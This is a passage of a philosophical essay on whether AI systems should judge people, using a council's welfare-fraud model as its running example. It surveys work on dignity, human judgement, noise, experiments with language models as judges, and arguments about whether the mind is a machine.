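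Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. It could therefore be necessary only while the judges are people. If one of those ends is to discourage people from imposing burdens they will never have to bear, the council could pursue it by running similar software on its members' expense claims. But nothing can replace being judged by an equal if that is valuable in itself, and the remaining disagreement is about whether it is.

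In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role reversal with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq answers that because mercy is discretionary, nobody has a right to it, so it can't support a right to a human decision. He is correct about individual rights, though the public might still want to keep officials who can show mercy. Our claimant isn't asking for mercy, because she says she has done nothing wrong. Mercy would matter more to someone who had hidden a week's wages to pay for a funeral.

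### Reciprocity and answering for a decision

*Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing a criminal. A patient may not mind whether a person or a machine makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. A defendant sentenced by a robot seems to lose something even if the sentence is less biased and less erratic than a human judge's. Tasioulas thinks the loss is one of reciprocity between fellow citizens. The defendant also needs reasons that he can recognise as reasons for putting him in prison, and a decision-maker whom others can hold to account. Engineers can correct or replace a program, but it can't answer for its decisions as a judge can.

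The benefits office's decision partly resembles each of Tasioulas's examples. Whether the claimant committed fraud is a question of fact, like whether a patient has a tumour. Deciding whether to stop paying a family's rent because of it is more like passing sentence in court. It would be consistent with Tasioulas's view to use the model to determine whether there was fraud, but require a person to decide whether to stop the payments.

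Tasioulas's contrast also understates what patients want. A patient could happily let a machine read their scan and still be appalled to learn the result from an automated text message. Tasioulas opens another paper with a passage from Plato's *Laws* in which one kind of doctor gives orders without explanation and another talks with patients and prescribes only after persuading them.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that debates about AI judges have focused too much on whether their decisions would conform to the law and too little on explainability, answerability and reciprocity. But he doesn't think these three considerations settle the matter by themselves.

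Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from similar ideals and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue, as in the objection to Kolodny's view of democracy, that automation leaves fewer people with power over others because it removes officials' discretion. A claimant who has to persuade an official may feel that she must look respectable, sound grateful and hide her anger, but she needn't do any of this when software decides. How much she gains depends on which official she would otherwise have met and whether she could have complained about him.

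### The dignity of the judge's office

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), focus on the dignity of the person who decides, whereas the arguments so far have mostly concerned the dignity of the person whose case is decided. They distinguish intrinsic dignity, which all human beings have and can't lose, from social dignity, which depends on a person's role and standing and can rise or fall. A judge has both. If a stranger who doesn't know she is a judge spits at her feet, he fails to show her the respect owed to anyone, but her dignity as a judge is unaffected.

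Tamez and Symons think AI mainly threatens social dignity. Judges earn respect by giving reasons and by deciding which claims to knowledge a court should accept. If they rely on opaque software and stop working through the reasons themselves, they will lose that respect and their courts will seem less legitimate. Tamez and Symons want AI to assist judges rather than replace them. They favor systems that provide explanations for their results, and they want judges to be trained in the limits of these tools.

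Tamez and Symons also conclude that intrinsic dignity has little to do with the effects of technology, because nothing can diminish it. That doesn't follow, because someone can fail to respect a person's intrinsic worth without diminishing it, as a torturer does. Susienka accuses those who automate high-stakes decisions of failing to respect people's worth. Tamez and Symons themselves accept that leaving old people in the care of robots arguably fails to honour their dignity.

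The standing of an office is, on its own, a weak reason for overriding an algorithm. Claimants don't owe officials a respected job, and Tamez and Symons acknowledge that it might be good for some roles to lose their dignity. Their argument is much stronger where the office's standing depends on work that benefits other people, such as giving a losing party reasons that an appeal court can check. Judges seem to feel strongly about this. Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* a strongly held belief in most jurisdictions that AI can't and shouldn't replace judicial decision-making, at least for now.

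### Huq's four justifications

European data-protection law contains a version of a right to a human decision, and Huq asks what could justify such a right. He notes that people choose a system's data, target and design, so every machine decision involves people to some extent. A meaningful right must therefore require human judgement after the machine has classified someone. He then examines four possible justifications.

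The first is accuracy, which Huq thinks usually favours machines in tasks that people and machines can both do. He also argues that due process has never guaranteed a correct result in every case, only a procedure that keeps errors to an acceptable level. He treats errors that fall mainly on one race or sex as a serious but separate problem, and giving the decisions to officials who make more errors wouldn't solve it.

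The second justification is the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq takes the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose case is very like our claimant's. She was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that if everyone can appeal to a human, undeserving applicants will appeal too, and officials can't reliably tell them from deserving ones. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money or education rather than those with the best case. He would rather improve the data and the model, which would also help people who never appeal.

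This is a good argument against assuming that appeals reduce the total number of errors, but it is a less convincing answer to Catherine Taylor. Huq says that a mistaken decision isn't in itself a legal or moral wrong, and he compares it with the wrongful convictions we tolerate when we require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But courts let convicted people appeal. We accept that a fair system will make some mistakes, but not that it may ignore someone who can point to one. An office could also assign the costs Huq describes correctly by asking for documents, as it would for any other disputed payment.

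Participation might matter even if it never changed a result. Huq doubts this, because the law often limits how people can take part and many defendants find a human court as baffling as an algorithm. But in a footnote he says he isn't sure he has a complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on such participation. He says only that he doesn't find the idea compelling as a general matter. Since Allan's view is close to what Tasioulas believes, much of the dispute remains unresolved.

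The third justification concerns how the state decides. It includes the complaint about averages and the demand for reasons. Huq observes that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build reasons into a model before anyone uses it. Those reasons explain why the office uses the model, but they don't show that anyone has considered the claimant.

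The last justification is the effect of human involvement on society. It slows the state down, which could be valuable when the state uses lethal drones, and it can counteract people's tendency to trust automated results too much. It might also limit the power that large institutions gain from their data. Huq shares some of these concerns but thinks that audits and direct limits on concentrated power would address them better than a right that individuals have to exercise one by one.

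He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The system's scores must match the observed frequencies, but it must also avoid relying on flawed training data, meet the usual industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves most of the details to later work.

Huq also says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, an exception that could be very large. He treats bail and welfare decisions as mostly predictions. Tasioulas criticises that view of bail, because judges also have to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the defendant's dependants. If Tasioulas is right about bail, Huq's own exception would keep those decisions with a human judge, so the two disagree less about dignity than about what officials are deciding.

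### A right to a better decision

Coglianese, who defended automation on democratic grounds, takes up Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He wants people to have a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. This improves on Huq's proposal in one respect, since a right to a well-calibrated machine decision doesn't help someone whose caseworker is careless. Coglianese even expects that people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide.

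Coglianese points out that overloaded offices already treat people coldly and can keep them waiting years for an answer. He also says that customers who need eBay's automated system for resolving disputes are more inclined to return to the site than those who never have a dispute. That may partly be because frequent customers have more disputes. And unlike an eBay customer, our claimant can't go elsewhere if she dislikes how the benefits office treats her.

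The main problem is that "better" is ambiguous. If it means "more often correct", Coglianese has assumed that the dignity arguments are wrong. If it includes being heard and getting an answer from somebody responsible, a slightly less accurate procedure might be better, and we still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for those things.

### What the claimant can ask for

The staff who checked claims by hand may have treated claimants as numbers just as much. Huq describes how an official can size a person up in minutes, air their failings and perhaps take a dislike to them. He suggests that an impersonal system might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma, and notes that users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

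Errors can offend people's dignity too. Suppose the staff wrongly stopped payments to 60 honest households a year, and the model wrongly stops payments to 30. If the council goes back to having a person decide every claim, about 30 more families a year will lose their rent money and be treated as cheats. It would be strange to tell them that the council chose the less accurate method out of respect for them. They could fairly reply, in Kant's terms, that the council was using them as a means of showing respect to everyone else.

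Some claimants would prefer the model for these reasons, and others wouldn't. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, but Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* cites research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. The office can let claimants choose whether to speak to someone without settling which preference is more common, provided that asking for a person doesn't delay their money or count against them.

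The least that dignity could require is that a person communicates the decision and answers for it. This has some value even if that person can't change anything, just as a doctor's kindness matters when the news is terrible. Susienka thinks it isn't enough, because officials who merely report a machine's output fail to take responsibility. An official can't sincerely endorse a decision he would have had to announce whatever he thought of it.

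A right to be heard goes further, and it fits most of the arguments. It treats the claimant as someone with rights and a point of view, and it requires a fellow citizen to answer her. But it would be a sham if nobody could act on what she said, so someone in the office must have the power to suspend or reverse the decision, even if that isn't the official who hears her.

That power can be quite limited. Dignity doesn't entitle an official to restart payments whenever he feels sorry for someone, because claimants he likes less have the same dignity. He could be allowed to continue the rent payments for a month while the claimant gets a report from the fire brigade, and to reverse the result if the report supports her. The case for having a person make the whole decision is much stronger for prison sentences, where the stakes are greater and the decision expresses the community's condemnation.

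The council could meet its members' original objection without withdrawing the model or losing its accuracy. It could forbid the software to stop any payment until an official has held the conversation. If the model flags 300 claims a month and each conversation takes half an hour, the council would need to pay for 150 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job.

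## What human judgement adds to calculation

If the council makes an official talk to every claimant before the office stops her money, the official has to be able to act on what she tells him. Otherwise the council is paying a full-time salary only for courtesy. Defenders of these conversations usually say that the official exercises judgement, whereas the fraud model only calculates. Calculating means getting from inputs to a result by fixed steps. Judgement is harder to define, and writers use the word for several abilities, some of which are much easier to automate than others.

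### The broken leg

Meehl, whose 1954 book began the systematic comparison of formulas with experts, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation's prediction. The equation may still be a good one, but it doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare among professors.

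The claimant's fire could be a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model leaves out. If the model is well calibrated, 830 of every 1,000 claims with her score of 0.83 are fraudulent and 170 are honest. Suppose that 34 of the honest households can produce a fire brigade report that explains their moves, and that two of the fraudulent ones have forged one. Only two of the 36 claimants with a report are then cheating, so the chance of fraud for someone like her is about 6%, even though 83% is accurate for the 1,000 claims as a whole.

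Suppose instead that she has no report and the official simply finds her convincing. If he believes 70% of honest claimants and 60% of dishonest ones, he will believe 119 honest and 498 dishonest claimants out of the 1,000. The chance of fraud among those he believes is still 81%, which is above the office's cut-off of 80%. Yet he may feel as sure of her as he would if she had the report.

Meehl's example is persuasive because anyone can check a broken leg and everyone knows that it would keep someone from going to the cinema. Few of the facts that strike an official as special are as easy to check or have such obvious consequences. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula seem to find too many exceptions. How often officials make the same mistake is an empirical question.

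If the office added a box for fire reports to its form, the official would lose his advantage, but only in cases involving fires. Next month a claimant may have irregular deposits because her neighbours are collecting money for her son's operation, and the form would have no box for that. Human judgement adds the ability to recognise that a fact is relevant even when nobody has listed it in advance.

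### When a rule misfires

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses cases where a law gives a bad result even though nobody has the facts wrong. He observes that laws have to be general, but some situations don't fit any general statement. When the lawgiver didn't foresee such a case, he says, the judge should decide as the lawgiver would have done if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of a stone.

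Suppose the council's rules deny the allowance to anyone with more than €10,000 in the bank. The claimant's insurer pays her €12,000 to replace what she lost in the fire, which puts her over the limit for one month. The rule exists to exclude people who can pay their own rent, but she is about to spend the money on beds and a cooker. An official who keeps paying her is practising equity. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the bank balance and the arithmetic are already correct.

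Equity is easy to abuse, because an official who dislikes the savings limit can always claim the council would have wanted an exception. If he has to write down the facts and the purpose he thinks the rule serves, the council can at least tell him when he is wrong, or rewrite the rule if the same exception comes up every month.

### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. This idea is close to the complaint about averages, which Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, also makes about predictive algorithms in court.

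Nobody meets this standard if it is taken literally, because officials generalise too. A more modest version is easier to defend. The fraud model's designers decided which facts count before the claimant applied, but an official can let her circumstances determine what he asks about. He might spend her whole half hour on the fire and the next claimant's on a custody dispute.

Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that some people may get more individual justice than others. If the official talks only to claimants who score between 0.8 and 0.9 and leaves the rest to the software, an honest family that scores 0.95 gets none.

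### Questioning the goal

After a year of these conversations, the official may notice that most of the families he meets moved because of fires, evictions or violence at home, and that the model detects upheaval about as well as fraud. He can then ask whether the office should be looking for fraud in this way at all. The model's designers trained it to predict the target they gave it, so its calculation has no step where that question could arise.

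*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) discusses criminal sentencing. An algorithm can try to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but that prediction doesn't settle how much the risk should affect his sentence. Solove and Matsumi worry that judges will give reoffending too much weight because they have a number for it. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) argues that rules become harder to change once programmers have turned them into software, so the law may stop keeping up with people's values.

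This is a good reason to employ officials who meet claimants, but not to let them override individual decisions. An official who thinks the goal is wrong should take his evidence to the council, which can change the goal for everyone.

### Weizenbaum and Cantwell Smith

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he distinguishes following rules that could be written out in full from a kind of judgement that draws on the experience of living a human life. People learn from having bodies, growing up in families and being hurt by others, and they can't put everything they learn into words.

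The AI pioneer John McCarthy asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point. He accepted that computers might make judicial decisions, even correct ones, but held that we still shouldn't give them the task, because they would decide on a basis that no human being should accept. He claimed less about machines than the Australian judge David Hodgson, who held that judging isn't algorithmic at all. But Weizenbaum's ethical claim is bolder, since no improvement in the performance of computers could refute it.

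Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) gives a modern version of Weizenbaum's argument in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This argument needs more support, because people happily accept strange methods when they work. Like Tasioulas's view, it is more plausible for a criminal sentence than for a medical diagnosis.

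The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith draws a similar contrast between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at. Judgement is careful thought by someone committed to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A reckoning system can process "three addresses in a year", but nothing is at stake for it in whether those flats exist. An official with good judgement cares whether the file is true, and distrusts it when it conflicts with the person in front of him. But many officials only reckon, for example when they tick boxes without thinking about the case.

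In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti (2026) uses this distinction to defend juries. She argues that an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors must attend to what kind it is. A score of 0.83 could rest on 20,000 similar files or on 12, and with 12 it is sensible to find out more. Software can count similar files too, so part of what she describes could be automated. The dread of punishing an innocent person, which she considers essential to judgement, is harder to automate.

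### The case against human judgement

Every ability described so far gives officials room to disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professionals disagree far more than they realise. In a 1981 survey, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. Irrelevant events also affect judges. Crootof cites a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan that found juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

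Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate two sources of error in numerical judgements. Bias is the distance between the average judgement and the right answer, and noise is how widely judgements spread around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. Then:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose officials decide how much overpaid claimants must return each month. If they set repayments €30 too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of €40, the average squared error is 900 + 1,600 = 2,500. Software with the same bias and no noise would reduce it to 900. But perfectly consistent software that set every repayment €50 too high would also have an average squared error of 2,500.

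Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the case that machines should replace people because people are often biased and erratic. They accept that people have these faults, but argue that machines do a different job, which favours whatever is easy to count, rather than the same job better. They also question whether there is always a right answer against which to measure error. A defendant either did or didn't commit the crime, but the proper length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for.

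They even defend some inconsistency. A college may want to apply the same standards to nearly all applicants but make room for one with an unusual history. They also argue that bias does less harm when it is inconsistent. A prejudiced official can refuse only the families whose cases he handles, but if every city uses the same biased model, the same families are refused everywhere.

That last argument is about who suffers from bias and doesn't show that fewer people suffer. If officials and a model both wrongly refuse 20% of honest immigrants on average, the same number of families lose their money. A family that applies again may have better luck with officials, but an auditor can find the pattern more easily in a model, and an engineer may be able to correct it for everyone at once. Which is better depends on whether anyone is checking for such patterns.

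### Software that can read a letter

Solove and Matsumi wrote in 2024 that machine decision-making couldn't yet incorporate emotion, morality or value judgements. In 2019, Crootof described AI as "brittle", meaning it couldn't step outside its instructions and use common sense in a new situation. She allowed that a breakthrough in machine intelligence might change this.

A current language model can read the claimant's letter about the fire, connect it to the three addresses and ask her for the fire brigade's report. It would very likely also catch the mistake about the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems. Meehl's example therefore no longer clearly separates people from machines, although it still shows the limits of a formula with a fixed list of inputs. The official has an advantage when nobody has written the relevant facts down or when the claimant can't write a clear letter.

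Language models also do fairly well at some everyday legal judgements. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, such as in disputes over accidents or contracts. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with human participants on 25 judgements of this kind and found that the models' answers generally tracked the people's. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the study also found worrisome trends. In legal interpretation, however, Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' judgements were unstable and poorly matched to people's.

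Software that responds to moving letters can also be misled by dishonest ones. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". Con artists fool officials too, but a trick that works on one official may fail on another, while a letter that works on the office's model could work again for anyone who copies it.

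### Models in the judge's seat

Several experiments have given models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already put to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. Its four versions vary how sympathetic the defendant seems and whether the lower court followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o and the students followed precedent regardless. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, also by Posner and Saran (2025), reports that the model still did not behave like the judges when told to consider sympathy or when asked to predict how a panel of judges would rule. With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges can have seen each one, so the comparison with judges rests on little data.

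Their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested decisions about which state's law should apply to a traffic accident. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, 61 federal judges followed the law in 52% of cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in all of them. Other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1, so not all language models follow the law strictly.

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. This experiment gives that view little support. The judges didn't favour the more sympathetic party. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, says that they also occasionally made factual or legal errors. Some departures from the rule may have been equitable, but others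 were mistakes.

Katz and Zamir (2026) tested equity more directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, but prompts about sympathy, or requests to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less rigid.

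The models could evidently produce either kind of answer but didn't combine them. In the benefits office, such a model would either refuse the claimant because of her insurance money or ignore the savings limit for everyone whose story was sympathetic enough. Some councils might still prefer software that applies the limit exactly and leaves exceptions to a person who can be held accountable for them.

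*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, a 2026 study, seems to be the best evidence for letting machines sentence. It gave two fictional criminal cases to GPT, Gemini, Claude and 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model came closer to the judges' average than a typical judge did. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

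But this test is very easy to pass. Suppose the judges average eight years for one of the cases and typically miss that average by two and a half. A program that printed "ten years" without reading the file would miss by only two. Averaging the 123 judges' sentences cancels out much of their individual noise but keeps any bias they share, so a model that had learned the same bias would score well for it. The study is good evidence that models are consistent, but much weaker evidence that their sentences are right.

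Consistency also causes problems when the bias is large. Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman of the Hebrew University compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI models with those of about a thousand people, on questions such as how much to lend a small business owner. According to GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), the people formed a general impression, while the models scored competence, honesty and kindness almost separately. The models also gave different amounts of money depending on a person's age or religion when every other detail was identical.

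*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models gave people less undeserved credit for prestige than human participants did, but had a stronger tendency to see victims as virtuous. The models' answers also varied between models and between runs. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), by contrast, found that models largely agreed with each other on legal questions, far more than people did, so agreement may depend on the task. Where models agree, a claimant gains little by asking a second model to check the first.

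### Which abilities remain in dispute

Most of these experiments predate the newest models, so the results can't establish what software is unable to do. Noticing an unexpected fact looks like the human advantage that models are most likely to match, at least when the fact is in the file. It is still unclear whether models can practise equity, and better models may not settle the question, because lawyers disagree about which of the judges' departures from the rules were wise.

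The quality of a model's reasons is also contested. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls legal interpretation by language models an attractive facade with nothing behind it. Posner makes the milder point that models are trained on judges' published reasons, which often differ from how judges decide. If so, a model could imitate judicial opinions perfectly and still miss much of what experienced judges do.

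A language model can question the office's goal by listing objections to its definition of fraud if someone asks for them, and the council might find the list useful. But if the model acted on those objections in 10,000 cases, it would be making policy that nobody had voted for. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that language models can't remove the need for human judgement in constitutional law, because somebody still has to choose what to ask the model and what to do with its answer. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to using models even to find the ordinary meaning of a law, because a prediction of what most people think would replace a judge's decision about what the law is.

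Some cases are so close that neither the official nor the model has a better claim to be right. Posner said of these, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His preference holds even if people are no better at close cases, because the claimant could ask the official why he decided against her, and the council could ask him why he keeps deciding that way.

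## What follows if the human mind is itself a machine

Weizenbaum thought that computers shouldn't judge people even if they could do it well, so his argument doesn't depend on rejecting mechanism, the view that the human mind is a machine. Many other defences of human judgement do seem to depend on rejecting it, because they contrast an official who judges with a machine that only calculates. That contrast disappears if judging is a kind of calculation that brains carry out. If mechanism is true, a defender of the fraud model could say that the official is just another, less accurate model and so shouldn't overrule a better one.

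### From reckoning to computation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as "reckoning", in which people put names together to make statements, and statements together to make arguments, much as an accountant adds up sums. René Descartes had recently argued that animals were machines but that humans also had an immaterial mind. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, dropped this exception in *Man a Machine* (1747). He pointed out that illness, hunger and drugs change how people think, and took this as a sign that the body does the thinking.

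Neither Hobbes nor La Mettrie could explain in any detail how a machine might reason. Alan Turing made a start in 1936 by analysing what a clerk does when calculating on paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, writes or erases something, and moves on, following a fixed rule at each step. Turing showed that a single machine, given the right instructions, could carry out any procedure of this kind. In 1950 he proposed a test for machine thinking, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

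From the 1960s, philosophers including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is computation performed by the brain. Many of its supporters define a mental state by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of, which would allow a computer, in principle, to have beliefs. Turing's mathematics shows what computation is, but it doesn't prove this theory because it leaves open whether everything people do is computation.

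### From ability to authority

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the idea that the human mind is a machine to forecast the future of work. McCay (2018) explains in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia* that Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for calculating, solving problems and reaching decisions. In his account, a vending machine follows an algorithm through gears and circuits, and people follow algorithms through sensations, emotions and thoughts.

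Harari argues that organisms are algorithms shaped by natural selection over millions of years. He adds that a calculation doesn't depend on the material of the calculator, since two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. So he sees no reason to think that living tissue can do anything that other materials will never replicate or surpass.

Even if the premises are true, this conclusion is only about what is possible in principle. An abacus can in principle be used to do the same sums as a supercomputer, but it is too slow to forecast tomorrow's weather in time. Harari's argument therefore doesn't show that any particular product, such as the fraud model, can do what an official does.

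Harari also predicts that people will hand over authority to algorithms, even when choosing a partner, because they will regard the algorithms as more competent. He may be right, but we would need to assume that whoever decides best has the right to decide before concluding that people ought to do this, or that a benefits office may let an algorithm make decisions about them. Estlund rejected that assumption in the argument for rule by experts, and the claim that the mind is a machine does not support it.

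Stone and Mittelstadt's example of the magistrate and Joe from down the road still works if both are machines, because only the magistrate holds an office. If ability doesn't give one human machine authority over another, it is hard to see why it should give authority to a silicon one. Someone who thinks ability does give authority doesn't need to claim that the mind is a machine, because an audit showing that the model performs better would be enough to make their case.

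If the human mind is a machine, we can't reply to Harari that no machine could ever do the official's job. Some philosophers want to keep that reply, so they deny that people are algorithms.

### A judge's case against mechanism

David Hodgson was an appeal judge in New South Wales who published widely on free will while on the bench. He accepted that people sometimes reason by strict rules, as in mathematics, but argued that most decisions involve what he called plausible reasoning, in which the reasons support a conclusion without entailing it. McCay quotes his example of a judge whose witnesses contradict each other and the documents. Some seem honest, others seem forgetful, and no formal rule determines how much each of these facts should count. Hodgson thought judges still reach reasonable, if fallible, decisions.

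The same happens when people choose what to do. Hodgson, in *Responsibility and Good Reasons* (2005), considers someone who is hungry but has promised to help a friend. He argues that hunger and obligation aren't quantities on a common scale, as forces in physics are, and so rejects David Hume's view that the stronger desire always wins. The reasons leave the matter open until the person decides.

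Hodgson then attributes decisions to consciousness. He argues that evolution wouldn't have produced consciousness if it did nothing, and suggests that it lets people respond to a situation as a whole. Because every such whole is unique and laws apply to classes of things, he concludes that no law, and so no algorithm, could determine the response. He also points out that quantum physics, on some interpretations, allows causes that make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it.

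Hodgson's argument from uniqueness is weak, because a general rule can cover a case that has never come up before. Probably nobody has ever multiplied 48,211,907 by 73,066,519, but the rules of multiplication already determine the answer. Hodgson would need to show that people respond to something in a situation that no general rule could take as input, and the novelty of each situation doesn't show that.

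Hodgson's other evidence is that judges can't state a rule that settles what to believe, but people can't state the rules by which they recognise a face either. He concedes that an unconscious algorithm might produce the decision, though he thinks this would leave consciousness with no function. *Hodgson's Black Box* suggests instead that consciousness is necessary for responsible choices but is causally continuous with the unconscious mechanisms around it. Evolution could then have favoured consciousness as a working part of the machine.

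Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will*, a review of Hodgson's last book, raises a different problem. Many philosophers think people don't usually choose their beliefs. On this view, a judge can choose which documents to reread, but not which witness he ends up believing. If this is right, the courtroom example doesn't contain the free decision Hodgson needs.

Even if Hodgson is right that officials have an ability unconscious software lacks, it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. If the reasons leave the result open, two conscientious officials could hear the same story about a fire and decide differently, and one of them would be wrong. Hodgson's theory is better at explaining why we might hold an official responsible for believing the claimant than why we should trust the official.

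McCay uses Hodgson to argue that people may keep some economic value when machines are more intelligent than they are, but only while the machines aren't conscious. His more cautious version is that weighing different kinds of reasons is very hard to automate, but not impossible. Current language models can produce a sensible discussion of whether to keep a promise or go to dinner, so even this version needs more support than it did in 2018.

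### What Gödel's theorem can and can't show

Another argument against mechanism comes from mathematical logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could check. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal theory $F$ is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a sentence $G_F$ that $F$ can't prove. Roughly, $G_F$ states that $F$ doesn't prove $G_F$, so if $F$ is consistent, $G_F$ is true.

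The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism. A machine that produces mathematical proofs works like a formal theory, so there is a true statement that it can't prove. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, and can do the same for any other machine, so no machine could equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument and connected it with a theory of consciousness.

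Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, traces the standard reply to a 1960 paper by Putnam. What a person can see is only a conditional:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F \text{ is true}$$

Under fairly general conditions, $F$ can prove this conditional too. To go beyond what $F$ can prove, the person has to know that $F$ is consistent. This is easy enough for simple arithmetic, but Lucas's argument requires that people can know it for every consistent theory, however long and strange.

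Nobody seems able to always tell whether a theory is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742, states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. We can add it as an axiom to a simple theory of arithmetic whose axioms are all true. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the original axioms are enough to prove that it is one, so the enlarged theory contradicts itself. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the enlarged theory is consistent. Anyone who could always tell whether a theory was consistent could therefore settle the conjecture by examining the enlarged theory.

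Raatikainen grants Lucas the smaller point that nobody can coherently claim to know, with mathematical certainty, both that a particular theory captures everything people can prove and that this theory is consistent. But a mechanist doesn't have to claim this, because she can think the evidence from neuroscience favours mechanism without knowing which machine she is.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. He thought his theorems supported the conclusion that either the human mind can surpass every machine, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. As Koellner points out, he didn't argue that they show the mind can't be mechanised.

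Lucas's argument fails, but that doesn't prove mechanism. Even if the argument succeeded, it would give the benefits official little help, because it concerns what an ideal mathematician could prove, and no claim for a housing allowance depends on that.

### Treating machines as persons

If these arguments fail, the human mind could still be a machine. Many philosophers think it is, or at least might be, and deny that this should change how we treat people.

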